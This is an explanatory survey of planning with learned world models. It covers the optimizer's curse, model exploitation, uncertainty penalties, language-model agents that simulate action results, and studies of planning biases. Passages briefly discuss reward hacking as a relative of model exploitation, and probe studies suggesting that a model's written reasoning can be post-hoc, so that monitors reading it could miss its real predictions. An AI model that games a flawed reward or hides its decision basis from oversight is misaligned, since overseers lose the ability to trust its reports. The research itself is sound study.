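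The effect is smaller when some options really are better, because the best option is then often chosen on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, found that a faulty simulation made their original paper understate how much of the effect remains in such cases. The figures below are for three equally spaced options, with the gap between neighbours measured in standard deviations of the error.

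| Gap | Average overestimate | Figure in the 2006 paper | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

The effect is also smaller when the options share errors. If the person bases both route estimates on the same guess about traffic, the estimates are either both 26 minutes or both 34, so on average the person expects 30 minutes, which is correct. A single world model probably makes similar errors about similar plans, so the figures for 100 or 1,000 independent estimates are likely too high for a planner that compares small variations on one plan.

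The same arithmetic applies to agents that improve their own tools. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) considers language-model agents that repeatedly edit a prompt or program, score each version on a set of tasks and keep the one with the highest score. Each score combines the version's real quality with an error, so the highest-scoring version is likely to have an error in its favour. The study therefore uses a separate set of tasks to estimate a version's real quality.

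### Shrinking the estimates

If all the estimates are equally precise and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet, so disappointment doesn't show that the choice was wrong. The overestimate does harm when the planner compares the plan with a more certain option. For example, a planner that expects 65 from a plan worth 50 would turn down a guaranteed 60.

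Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the planner knew about such options beforehand. Suppose the true values of plans of this kind are normally distributed with mean *m* and variance τ², and the estimate V has an error variance of σ². The best forecast is then

m + w × (V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Weighting each estimate by its reliability shrinks it towards the mean, and shrinks a noisy estimate more than a precise one. For example, suppose plans of this kind are worth 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Plan A has an estimate of 80 with an error of 30, and plan B has an estimate of 60 with an error of 10. The weight for A is 400/1,300, or 0.31, so its forecast is 52. The weight for B is 400/500, or 0.8, so its forecast is 56. The planner should choose B, although A had the higher estimate.

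Shrinking removes the disappointment because the new forecast is the average true value of all plans with that estimate. If the errors are independent, learning that the plan also ranked first gives no further reason to lower the forecast. Ben-Haim points out that this method requires knowing the distribution of true values, which is difficult. If a planner assumes too high a mean, its chosen plans will still fall short of their forecasts on average.

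A planner can also estimate the chosen plan's value again from fresh evidence. The new estimate played no part in the choice, so the choice doesn't bias it upwards. This works only if the new estimate's error is independent of the old one's, which is hard to guarantee when both estimates come from models. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed 53 papers and found that 25 defended their predicted gains by citing the model's accuracy, and 19 by showing that the gains were stable. It demonstrates that accuracy, stability and calibration can all be present even when the predicted gains come only from selection. Evaluating the choice with a second model trained on separate data isn't enough either, unless that model has the right form and its training doesn't favour simpler answers. Two models that simplify the world in the same way may overrate the same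 plan.

### When search finds the model's mistakes

Random error alone can produce the selection effect, whereas model exploitation involves errors in particular parts of the model, where a search can find them. For example, a world model of a maze might leave out one section of wall. Most routes don't pass that spot, so the model predicts a typical route accurately. But a planner that looks for the shortest route will go through the gap every time, because it makes the route shorter. More rollouts of the same plan would repeat the mistake, and more candidate plans would make it more likely that one of them uses the gap.

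In the fireball game described earlier, Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting any fireballs. The trick did not work in the real game. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the phrase "model exploitation" to this work and to a 2019 paper by Michael Janner and colleagues, although engineers had written about exploiting uncertain models since the 1990s.

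A planner can have both problems. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested a robot planner that scored its plans with a reward function learned from preferences. Searching harder lowered the true return on every task except opening a window. With a perfect scoring function, searching harder maintained or improved the return on every task but one, so most of the decline came from the learned reward function.

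To separate the two problems, the study examined the learned function's score for the episode the robot carried out. On a drawer task with computer-generated preferences, this score rose sharply while the true return fell, so the robot had reached situations that the function overrated, as in the maze with the missing wall. On a plate-sliding task, and with preferences from people, the score of the executed episode fell as well. The plans had scored well when the planner selected them, but the high scores did not last once it replanned, as expected from the selection effect.

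The errors in that study were in the scoring step, but the comparison would also work for errors in a world model. If the planner's rollouts show the robot taking a shortcut that it never gets through in practice, the executed episode will score badly even by the planner's own standard.

### Reversed rankings

A forecaster can be far too optimistic and still rank plans correctly, as Forecaster B did. The reverse also happens. If plan A would earn 10 in reality and plan B would earn 9, a model that predicts 9.4 and 9.5 is almost correct but leads the planner to the wrong plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds its definition on this difference. Let J(π) be the average return of a policy π, either in reality or according to the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

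J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

The paper's main theorem applies to policies that choose actions with adjustable probabilities, such as turning left 70 per cent of the time at a certain junction. It assumes that the set of available policies includes at least one policy together with every small adjustment to its probabilities, and that the policies' returns are not all equal in reality, nor all equal in the model. Under these assumptions, the model either ranks all the policies in the order of their real returns or reverses the order of at least one pair.

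Under the theorem's conditions, no simplified model can treat some policies as equally good when they aren't, yet be right whenever it ranks one above another. A model like that would have lost detail without ever misleading the planner.

The proof can be explained geometrically by treating each policy as a point on a map and its return as the height of the ground there. Reality and the model then give two landscapes over the same map. If the steepest way up differs between them at some point, some direction climbs in one landscape and descends in the other, so two nearby policies along that direction have opposite rankings. If the steepest way up is the same everywhere, the landscapes have the same contour lines and rank all policies alike. Checking a small region of the map is enough because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in one region extends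 to the rest.

Limiting the planner to nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem, since the theorem applies to those as well. However, the theorem shows only that a reversed pair exists. The two policies may differ only slightly in return, and the planner may never compare them. The theorem also doesn't cover a planner that chooses from a short list. An imperfect model can rank ten given plans correctly, although the paper found no simple conditions that guarantee this.

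Model exploitation is closely related to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score from a reward function that fails to capture what its designers wanted. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in terms of reversed rankings too, but compared two reward functions instead of two world models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for any ranking a faulty world model reverses, some faulty reward function would reverse it in the same way. A faulty world model can't always reproduce a reversal caused by a faulty reward function. For example, if the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, no error about the consequences can change the ranking, but a reward for the wrong button can. A good reward function therefore doesn't remove the need for a good world model, or vice versa.

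### How far ahead a model can be trusted

Tiny reversals seldom matter, so the paper also examines when a model can reverse a pair by more than some tolerance ε. This means that one policy is better by more than ε in reality, while the other is better by more than ε in the model. Whether such a reversal is possible depends on how far ahead the planner looks, measured by the horizon 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The horizon equals the total return from a reward of 1 at every step, so a discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10.

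Let δ be the model's largest one-step error, meaning the most by which the model and reality can differ over the probability of any outcome of any action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal can exceed ε as long as the horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For an error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, this gives

H = [2 + √(0 + 400)] / 2 = 11

An example shows where the 11 comes from. An agent earns 1 at every step while it stays on a path. One action always keeps it there, and another has a 1 per cent chance of making it fall off for good. At a horizon of 11, always taking the safe action earns 11, and always taking the risky one earns 11/(1 + 10 × 0.01) = 10. Suppose the world model swaps the two actions. Its error is at most 0.01 at any step, but it rates the risky policy 1 higher than the safe one, when the safe policy is actually better by 1. At any longer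 horizon, the reversal would exceed the tolerance.

With the tolerance fixed at 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ:

| Largest one-step error | Safe horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 33 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |

Looking ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 corresponds to a horizon of about 333 steps. If its rewards lay between 0 and 1, the formula would guarantee this tolerance only for a model whose error never exceeded about nine in a million.

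The guarantee is hard to use for such a system. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions and an agent that can see the whole state, and a robot with a camera meets neither condition. The formula also depends on the model's worst error anywhere, which average accuracy doesn't measure. A model that is completely wrong about one action in one state has a safe horizon of only 2 at this tolerance, even if the planner would never go near that state. A planner that looks beyond the safe horizon may therefore still do well.

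A planner with a short horizon can still fail because it doesn't look far enough ahead to see the goal, as the robot planner with five-step rollouts did. The formula concerns only how closely the model and reality agree about returns over that horizon.

### Planners that showed little exploitation

Two recent studies looked for exploited model errors in working planners and found little sign of them. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, tested a planner that starts from action sequences proposed by a learned policy and adjusts them in the direction that raises the world model's predicted return. On one task, swinging a two-link pendulum upright, they compared predicted and actual returns for three trained agents over ten test episodes each and found only small differences. This version had no penalty for uncertain predictions, so the penalty can't explain the result.

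Spieler and Behnke suggest that short rollouts and replanning at every step limited the errors. The planner also searched very little. It considered five sequences of 15 steps and adjusted each once, using 75 model evaluations per decision, compared with 120,000 for two earlier planners in the same test. Because it stayed so close to a trained policy, it had few chances to exploit the model's errors.

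*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) compared planners that search in different ways. A simulated robot had to drive to a series of goals without entering a hazard, using a world model trained only on recordings. Some planners sampled many action sequences and refined the best. Successive convexification instead repeatedly solved a simplified version of the planning problem, based on the slopes of the model's predictions. Following those slopes might lead a planner straight to the model's errors.

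All the planners were optimistic by nearly the same amount. Predicted returns exceeded actual ones by 2.05 to 2.19 with ten-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 with thirty-step plans. Younger expected an excess of this kind because the model's value network, which estimates what happens after the last planned step, learns from the better outcomes in the recordings instead of the average ones. Much of the optimism may therefore have been in the model before any planner searched it.

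The comparison can't detect exploitation that all the planners have in common. Testing a robot that followed the recorded behaviour without planning would show how much of the excess occurs without a search. Giving the sampling planners 128 times as many candidates had mixed effects. On one of the two tasks, it raised one planner's return from 0.87 to 1.15 with hardly any change in safety. Another planner's return barely changed, but the share of its episodes that ended in a hazard rose from 18 to 26 per cent. Younger trained only one model for each setting, so these differences may not generalise.

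These results don't contradict the theorem, because it concerns rankings and neither study counted reversed rankings. Adding 2 to the forecast for every plan doesn't change the ranking, and two plans can be ranked in the wrong order even when the average gap is small.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

Engineers often try to keep the planner from exploiting model errors by making it pessimistic where the model is uncertain. The planner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted return, so a plan that enters unfamiliar states must look much better to be chosen. Some harsher methods treat any very uncertain step as the end of the episode.

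In Dream-MPC, an ensemble of networks predicts the value of each step, and the penalty is

0.01 × (average prediction) × (standard deviation of the predictions)

Suppose the networks give a familiar plan an average value of 50, with a standard deviation of 2, and an unfamiliar plan 55, with a standard deviation of 15. Subtracting the penalty once gives the familiar plan a score of 50 − 1 = 49 and the unfamiliar one 55 − 8.25 = 46.75, so the planner takes the familiar plan. Multiplying by the average makes the penalty suit tasks of different scales, but it also turns the penalty into a bonus for uncertainty when the predicted value is negative.

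Spieler and Behnke also added this penalty to two existing agents, TD-MPC2 and BMPC, which plan by sampling hundreds of action sequences. The table gives average scores on three collections of simulated control tasks.

| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | With penalty | BMPC | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 657 | 652 | 711 | 712 |
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| HumanoidBench | 761 | 166 | 769 | 608 |

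The large drops on HumanoidBench come mostly from one very high-scoring task, in which a humanoid robot reaches for a target. On that task, the penalty cut TD-MPC2's score from 5,037 to 399 and BMPC's from 4,125 to 2,279. Without it, TD-MPC2's average falls only from 150 to 133, and BMPC's rises from 289 to 370. Each score comes from three trained agents, so small differences may be due to chance.

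Penalizing uncertainty can do damage because an unfamiliar action can be both uncertain and good. The penalty lowers the forecast for every uncertain plan, including those that the model already underrates. Shrinking forecasts toward the average for their kind would instead raise those below it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a different compromise for decisions based on data, weighing a decision rule's predicted gain against how convincingly a later test is likely to confirm it.

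A penalty also needs an uncertainty estimate that rises and falls with the model's error. On a task where a simulated dog runs, Spieler and Behnke found a rank correlation of 0.68 between the ensemble's disagreement and the error in its value estimates when a sampling planner chose the actions, and 0.46 when Dream-MPC chose them. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning on this task, but in other latent models it can stay low while errors grow. The selection effect also applies to the uncertainty estimate, because a planner that subtracts estimated uncertainty will favour plans whose uncertainty it underestimates.

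### Repairing the model with judgements of realism

Pessimism steers the planner away from the model's errors but doesn't correct them. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting them with human judgements. A person watches two imagined rollouts and picks the one that looks more physically realistic. This needs no new recordings, and the person doesn't need to be skilled at the task, since almost anyone can see that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall.

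When people compare a model's simulated rollouts, they have to be asked which one is more realistic. If one rollout reaches the exit of a maze in three steps by going through a wall, and another takes seven steps to walk round it, a person asked which is better at the task might choose the first. Training the model on that answer would reinforce the error.

The method turns each answer into a correction of the world model. For each rollout, it adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the steps, which produces a total ℓ. The model's predicted probability that a person will find rollout 1 more realistic than rollout 2 is

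1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

If the walk round the maze has a total of −3 and the route through the wall has a total of −1, the model gives the walk only a 12 per cent chance of looking more realistic. If the person picks the walk as more realistic, training raises the probabilities of its steps and lowers those of the steps through the wall.

Each answer gives little information about a world, so learning a model from scratch this way takes many answers. In small puzzle worlds, it took about a million to match a model trained on 1,000 recorded steps. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model, and most of its questions are about rollouts from situations in which an ensemble's predictions differ. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it on mazes, using 1,600 answers to repair models trained on 500 recorded steps. The table gives the percentage of steps that the models predicted correctly.

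| Maze | Before repair | Situations chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In a separate test on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while asking about random situations made it slightly worse, likely because training on rollouts it already predicted well overwrote some of what it had learned.

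These results are promising, but a computer program supplied the answers by comparing each prediction with the true outcome. People would make mistakes and might miss subtle errors, such as a floor that is slightly too slippery. RENEW would also generate few questions about situations in which all the networks make the same mistake. And better prediction doesn't by itself stop exploitation. In a maze with 200 possible steps, an accuracy of 97.2 per cent would leave five or six wrong, and one missing section of wall is enough to make a planner that searches for the shortest route choose a path that is really blocked.

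### People, who compare fewer plans

Of the biases covered so far, the selection effect seems most likely to have the same cause in people and machines, because the same arithmetic applies to anyone or anything that takes the highest of several noisy estimates. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* lists earlier work on the problem in business, where managers' chosen projects fell short of their forecasts, and in auctions. When a jar of coins is auctioned and is worth the same to every bidder, the winner is likely to be the person who overestimated its value most. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) suggests everyday cases, such as a checkout queue that turns out slower than it looked or a second date that is duller than the first.

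People probably compare far fewer plans than a program does. TD-MPC2 simulates 512 sequences of three steps several times for each action. At 800 milliseconds per imagined state, the earlier estimate for conscious thought, a person would need about 20 minutes to simulate them once. Comparing fewer plans means a smaller selection effect only if the errors are the same size. If someone chooses among three equally good routes with a typical error of ten minutes, the chosen route will take 8.5 minutes longer than expected on average. If a program chooses among 500 such routes with a typical error of two minutes, the difference will be about six minutes. Groups can also search more widely than their members. Each bidder in an auction may make only one estimate, but the highest estimate wins.

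People who compare only a few plans are also less likely to pick one that looks good because of an error in their mental model, though a single false belief can be enough to mislead them. Someone who wrongly thinks a footbridge to the platform is open will plan to cross it whenever that looks quickest. They will probably stop choosing that route once they find the bridge closed, but a program with a fixed world model will keep choosing it until someone retrains the program or gives it a way to remember the failure.

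Selection can't explain all human optimism about plans. The students in Newby-Clark and colleagues' study hadn't chosen their assignments for looking quick, so selection among tasks can't explain why their forecasts were too early. They might have considered several ways of doing the work and chosen the one that looked fastest, but their scenarios mentioned few problems, which suggests they simply overlooked what could go wrong.

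## Simulating in words: language models that predict the results of their actions

The students in Newby-Clark and colleagues' study simulated their assignments in words, and language models can plan in words too. But the text a model writes before it acts may not contain a simulation. Suppose an agent has to move a train booking to another day as cheaply as possible, and the web page has a "cancel" button and a "change date" button.

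In a search, a program prompts a language model to predict the result of each possible click. The model writes, for example, that cancelling would cost £20 and changing the date £5. The program then compares the predictions and picks a button. An agent without such a program may write the same predictions in its chain of thought (the reasoning a language model writes before it answers or acts) and then click "change date". Or it may write only that the user wants to save money, so "change date" is the right choice. This reasoning sounds like planning, but it isn't evidence of simulation because it predicts no results.

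### Predicting before acting

In 2023 Shibo Hao and colleagues described an early search of this kind in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. A language model predicted the state after each possible step, and the program searched over the predicted sequences. In 2024 Yu Gu and colleagues applied the idea to websites with WebDreamer, the planner described earlier.

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to agents that operate a computer. The agent first retrieves tutorials for the website or program it has to use. A language model then proposes several actions if it is uncertain, or one if it is confident, and drops any duplicates. For each remaining action, it writes several imagined steps in a single piece of reasoning, whereas WebDreamer calls the model repeatedly. It ranks the imagined sequences against one another, because Mei and colleagues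 found that scoring them separately could miss subtle differences between plausible ones, and the agent takes the top-ranked action. When the model proposes only one action, there is nothing to rank it against, so the simulation can't correct a confident mistake.

Other systems build prediction into the agent's training. *WMLLM* (2026) makes an agent predict the consequences of each solution before trying it, and includes the prediction error in the training signal. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained language models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other environments. Learning to predict the environment's responses also improved a model's performance as an agent on seven benchmarks. The team argues that an agent able to predict the result of an action before taking it should, in principle, do no worse than one that can't. Whether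 it does in practice depends on how accurate its predictions are and how it uses them.

### How accurate the predictions are

Recognising the right result is easier than writing it. Mei and colleagues showed three older models a page, an action and two possible next pages. The models picked the correct page 77 to 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they had to write a whole procedure for a task, only 50 to 65 per cent of their procedures matched the reference. Mei and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the longer horizon, but the models may have lacked knowledge of how these websites and programs worked. Giving them tutorials raised the figure to between 85 and 95 per cent, but the reference procedures also came from tutorials, so the added text contained much of the answer.

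*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without requiring such background knowledge. The models received the full contents of a small simulated system, such as a booking database, along with an action and the program code that carries it out, so they did not have to guess at hidden actions by others. They had to predict the system's reply and every change to its stored data.

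On 100 actions that changed nothing, every model predicted the data correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. On 300 actions that changed something, the models were right 10 to 23 per cent of the time, or 19 to 25 per cent when they could reason first. The table gives the lowest and highest of the seven models' scores without reasoning.

| Changes to the data | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% |
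| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

Accuracy recovers a little in the last row because some large updates are repetitive. For example, blocking out ten consecutive dates in a calendar makes ten changes that all follow one template. The near-perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always predicted no change would get 100 per cent there. Several models predicted no change at all for many of the larger updates, much as GPT-6-Luna too often predicted that a market price would stay the same.

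Some errors were unavoidable. Checking a one-time passcode, for example, updates five values, one of which is the exact time of the check. Qwen3.5 identified all five but got the time wrong by 34 seconds, so its prediction counted as a failure. Values of this kind appeared in only about a quarter of the failures on actions with three or more changes. More often, the models left out side effects, even though they had the program code. When an action with several changes should have added something new, such as a log entry for returned equipment, failed predictions omitted the addition 68 to 79 per cent of the time. People also leave out details when they imagine events.

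A planner may not notice such omissions, because the predicted reply can be exactly right even when the predicted data are wrong. For four of the models, this was true of 50 to 64 per cent of the wrong data predictions on these larger updates. The simulated reply confirms that someone has returned the equipment, but the next simulated step starts from the wrong data.

### Expecting success and expecting failure

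The errors in *EnvSimBench* didn't all favour success. In one case, an action added three valid wildlife observations, but four models predicted that the system would reject them. One model described the observations as duplicates made within a minute of each other, though they were more than 11 days apart. The other three described valid latitudes, such as 38.75, as invalid. In another case, a model predicted that a task was already complete, though its prompt listed the task as in progress.

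Training can lead a model to predict success by default, as Yang and colleagues argue it did in robot world models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model only on actions that changed the data, then tested it on 20 actions that failed and 80 that changed nothing. It never gave the right reply, and instead wrote messages announcing a successful change. It had therefore learned to announce changes in general, not only to overlook failures. It still predicted the data correctly for 96 of the 100 actions. Training on a mixture that included failures and unchanged data raised the share of correct replies to 78 per cent.

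This habit does the most damage when an agent has to choose among plans that often fail. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to predict what a machine-learning program will print, including error messages and its final score, without running it. Of the 497,056 programs in the training data, 52 per cent crashed and 7 per cent ran out of time or were interrupted. Ko and colleagues kept these failures because, they argue, a simulator trained only on runs without errors is least accurate on faulty programs, where accurate predictions matter most to the search.

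Suppose 60 of 100 candidate programs would crash. A simulator trained only on runs that didn't crash predicts a score for every program. If those scores are unrelated to crashing, the program with the best score has a 60 per cent chance of crashing. A simulator that detects 50 of the 60 crashes leaves 50 programs to choose from, of which 10 would crash, so the risk falls to 20 per cent.

The next table compares the trained model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model without this training. It gives the percentage of programs whose printed output each model predicted correctly.

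| What the program did | Programs | MLE-World | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran cleanly | 525 | 86.8 | 35.6 |
| Crashed | 1,094 | 76.0 | 46.7 |
| Timed out or was interrupted | 81 | 46.1 | 1.6 |
| All | 1,700 | 77.9 | 41.1 |

The programs were new to both models, but MLE-World had trained on other programs for the same tasks. On three tasks left out of its training, its accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent, compared with 42.1 per cent for DeepSeek.

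Even imperfect predictions helped an agent choose. From the same 150 starting points, a method that merged four candidate programs into one reached an average leaderboard percentile of 20.6 when given their predicted output, and 14.0 when given only their code. Ko and colleagues also had the agent run programs mainly when the simulator's confidence was low, which cut real running time by 30 to 40 per cent with broadly similar results. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a related system that runs a few of its top-rated proposals, the ones most likely to be overrated because of the selection effect, and gives the results to its simulator.

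Some prompts include instructions meant to prevent optimism. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs a model predicting the results of web actions not to assume that a task will succeed, and to treat later steps as less certain. Such instructions might lower the model's confidence in every plan without helping it identify the plans that will fail.

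### Agents that ignore a simulator or use it badly

An agent with better predictions can still fail if it uses them badly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* by giving nine models an exact copy of their environment where they could try out actions. One task was to cross a frozen lake, where falling into a hole ends the episode. The others were navigation, moving objects with a robot arm, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. At each step, the agent could either simulate an action or take it.

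| Model | Episodes with any simulation | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

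Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator. Llama-4-Maverick, which simulated in almost every episode, lost the most, falling 8 points. The reported rates imply about 680 episodes per model, so a change of a few points could be due to chance, but a fall of 8 points probably isn't. When the researchers required every agent to simulate before acting, average success fell further. There were also real gains, such as GPT-5's rise from 77 to 89 per cent on the frozen lake. GPT-5 never used the simulator on a separate set of questions about images, where a video model supplied the predictions.

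The copied environments made no prediction errors, so the harm must have come from how the agents used them. Qian and colleagues sort the failures into three groups. In the first, agents simulated when they had no need to, or didn't when they should have. In the second, they asked for unclear simulations or misread the results. In the third, they failed to turn the results into steady progress, replanning repeatedly or repeating the same actions. GPT-4o helped label the cases, so the exact share in each group is uncertain.

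Agents often simulated only the action they already favoured. Qian and colleagues found that this can strengthen a mistaken belief, particularly on the image questions, where an unclear request can produce a plausible picture of the wrong answer. They suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them, as a search does automatically. Predictions may have helped in *MLE-World* despite their errors partly because a fixed procedure decided what to simulate and when to use the result.

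The experiment's design may explain some of the harm. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, each simulated action uses one of the agent's limited steps, so an agent that simulates a lot may run out. Simulated results also go into the same history as real ones, whereas Seer, the system for research agents described earlier, keeps them apart. Episodes with more simulations succeeded less often, but difficult episodes probably prompt more simulations.

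A prompt that encouraged simulation barely changed how often GPT-4o and GPT-5 used it. Training a small Qwen model on 531 successful examples made it simulate more, but raised its success on the frozen lake only from 45 to 48 per cent. Without any simulator, GPT-5's success on the frozen lake rose from 77 to 82 per cent when it had to write down an expected result before each action. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may use simulators better.

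### Why a detailed plan sounds likely

Writing a plan out in detail can also make it seem more likely to work than it is. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, as people did with the cannonball and the sphere. Their best-known question describes Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Many people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) shows formally that no Bayesian model can give such answers, because Bayesian models follow the ordinary rules of probability.

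Tversky and Kahneman found it in forecasts as well. One group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union would then break down. Another group estimated the chance of a breakdown in relations for any reason, and their estimates were lower. The invasion makes the story more convincing because it supplies a cause for the breakdown, but adding it can't raise the probability.

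People also overestimate the chance that a long series of events will all happen, even when the events don't form a story. In an experiment that Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90 per cent red. Most preferred the series, although its chance of success was only 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. A common explanation is that people start from the 90 per cent and adjust it too little.

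A plan is a series of this kind. If each of 20 steps has a 95 per cent chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

For the plan to succeed 90 per cent of the time, each step would need to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time. Real plans can succeed more often than this calculation implies. If every step depends on the same thing, such as whether a website is working, the steps succeed or fail together, and the whole plan may succeed almost as often as a single step. An agent that notices each failure and can retry once, with the same chance of success, completes each step 99.75 per cent of the time and the whole plan 95 per cent of the time.

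Language models can answer the original Linda question correctly and still make the error it tests for. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked a model called Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev was right all 500 times on the original version and wrong all 500 times on an edited one. It may have learned the answer to the original from its training text. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changes the question so that such a memorised answer would be wrong. It states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement.

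Neither test involves a plan, so they are weak evidence about whether language models overrate long plans. To test this directly, researchers could ask a model for the probability that each step succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded, and separately for the probability that the whole plan succeeds. If the model's answers were consistent, the probability for the whole plan would equal the product of the probabilities for the steps.

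The way language models assign probabilities to text would not explain such an error. A model's probability for a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so adding words can't raise it. But when asked about a plan's chances, a model generates an answer without having to calculate this product, and that answer may reflect how people write about convincing plans.

### Whether the written prediction produced the choice

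In a search, the written predictions affect the choice because the program uses them to compare actions. Predictions in a chain of thought may not affect the choice, since the model may have selected an action before writing anything.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how early two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call a tool. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probe could predict their choices with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on two sets of tasks. Its prediction at that point matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also found that a probe could predict a model's final answer before the reasoning began.

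A probe might succeed just by detecting that a suitable tool was available. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity, adding or subtracting the pattern that distinguished tool calls from other responses. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of choices in models that reasoned before choosing, while a pattern from an unrelated task reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool controlled the volume. The unaltered model replied that it couldn't play music, whereas the altered model's reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

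This shows that a model can write a justification for a choice that researchers have imposed on it. It doesn't show that the early activity determined the choice, because the researchers kept altering the activity while the model wrote. The alteration also changed Qwen3-4B's choice more often when the model reasoned first. In one test, it produced a tool call in 62 per cent of cases with reasoning and 29 per cent without, so the written reasoning may have contributed to the choice.

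The explanation for an action can form later than the action itself. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that had to state what type of intervention they were making. When a base model named the wrong type, a probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning matched the named type in 40 per cent of cases and the correct type in 20 per cent. Before the reasoning, the probe's predictions did not clearly favour the type the model would name.

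*Fast ECoT* (2025) tested a robot's reasoning more directly by making the robot act before it had finished reasoning. Even with no reasoning, the robot's action was fairly close to the one it chose after reasoning in full, probably because the underlying model had first learned to act without reasoning.

These studies don't test written predictions of an action's results. In the booking example, a researcher could test these by swapping the two predicted costs in the agent's text, so that cancelling appears to cost £5 and changing the date £20. If the agent still clicked "change date", the written costs probably hadn't determined its choice.

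An agent could be predicting the results of its actions internally even if its written reasoning doesn't mention them. Esakkiraja and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jack Lindsey and others, who found that the language model Claude plans rhyming words before it completes a line of poetry. If an agent predicts results in a similar way, someone monitoring its written reasoning would not see those predictions.

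## Forecasting one's own success and completion time

A planner can also forecast whether a whole task will succeed or how long it will take. These forecasts are easier to check than a predicted web page or video, because the outcome is a yes, a no or a date.

### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky introduced the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report that became a better-known paper in 1979. They noted that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have missed many earlier schedules, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. *Backward planning* includes this point in its definition of the fallacy, in which people underestimate the time a task will take although they realise that similar tasks have taken longer.

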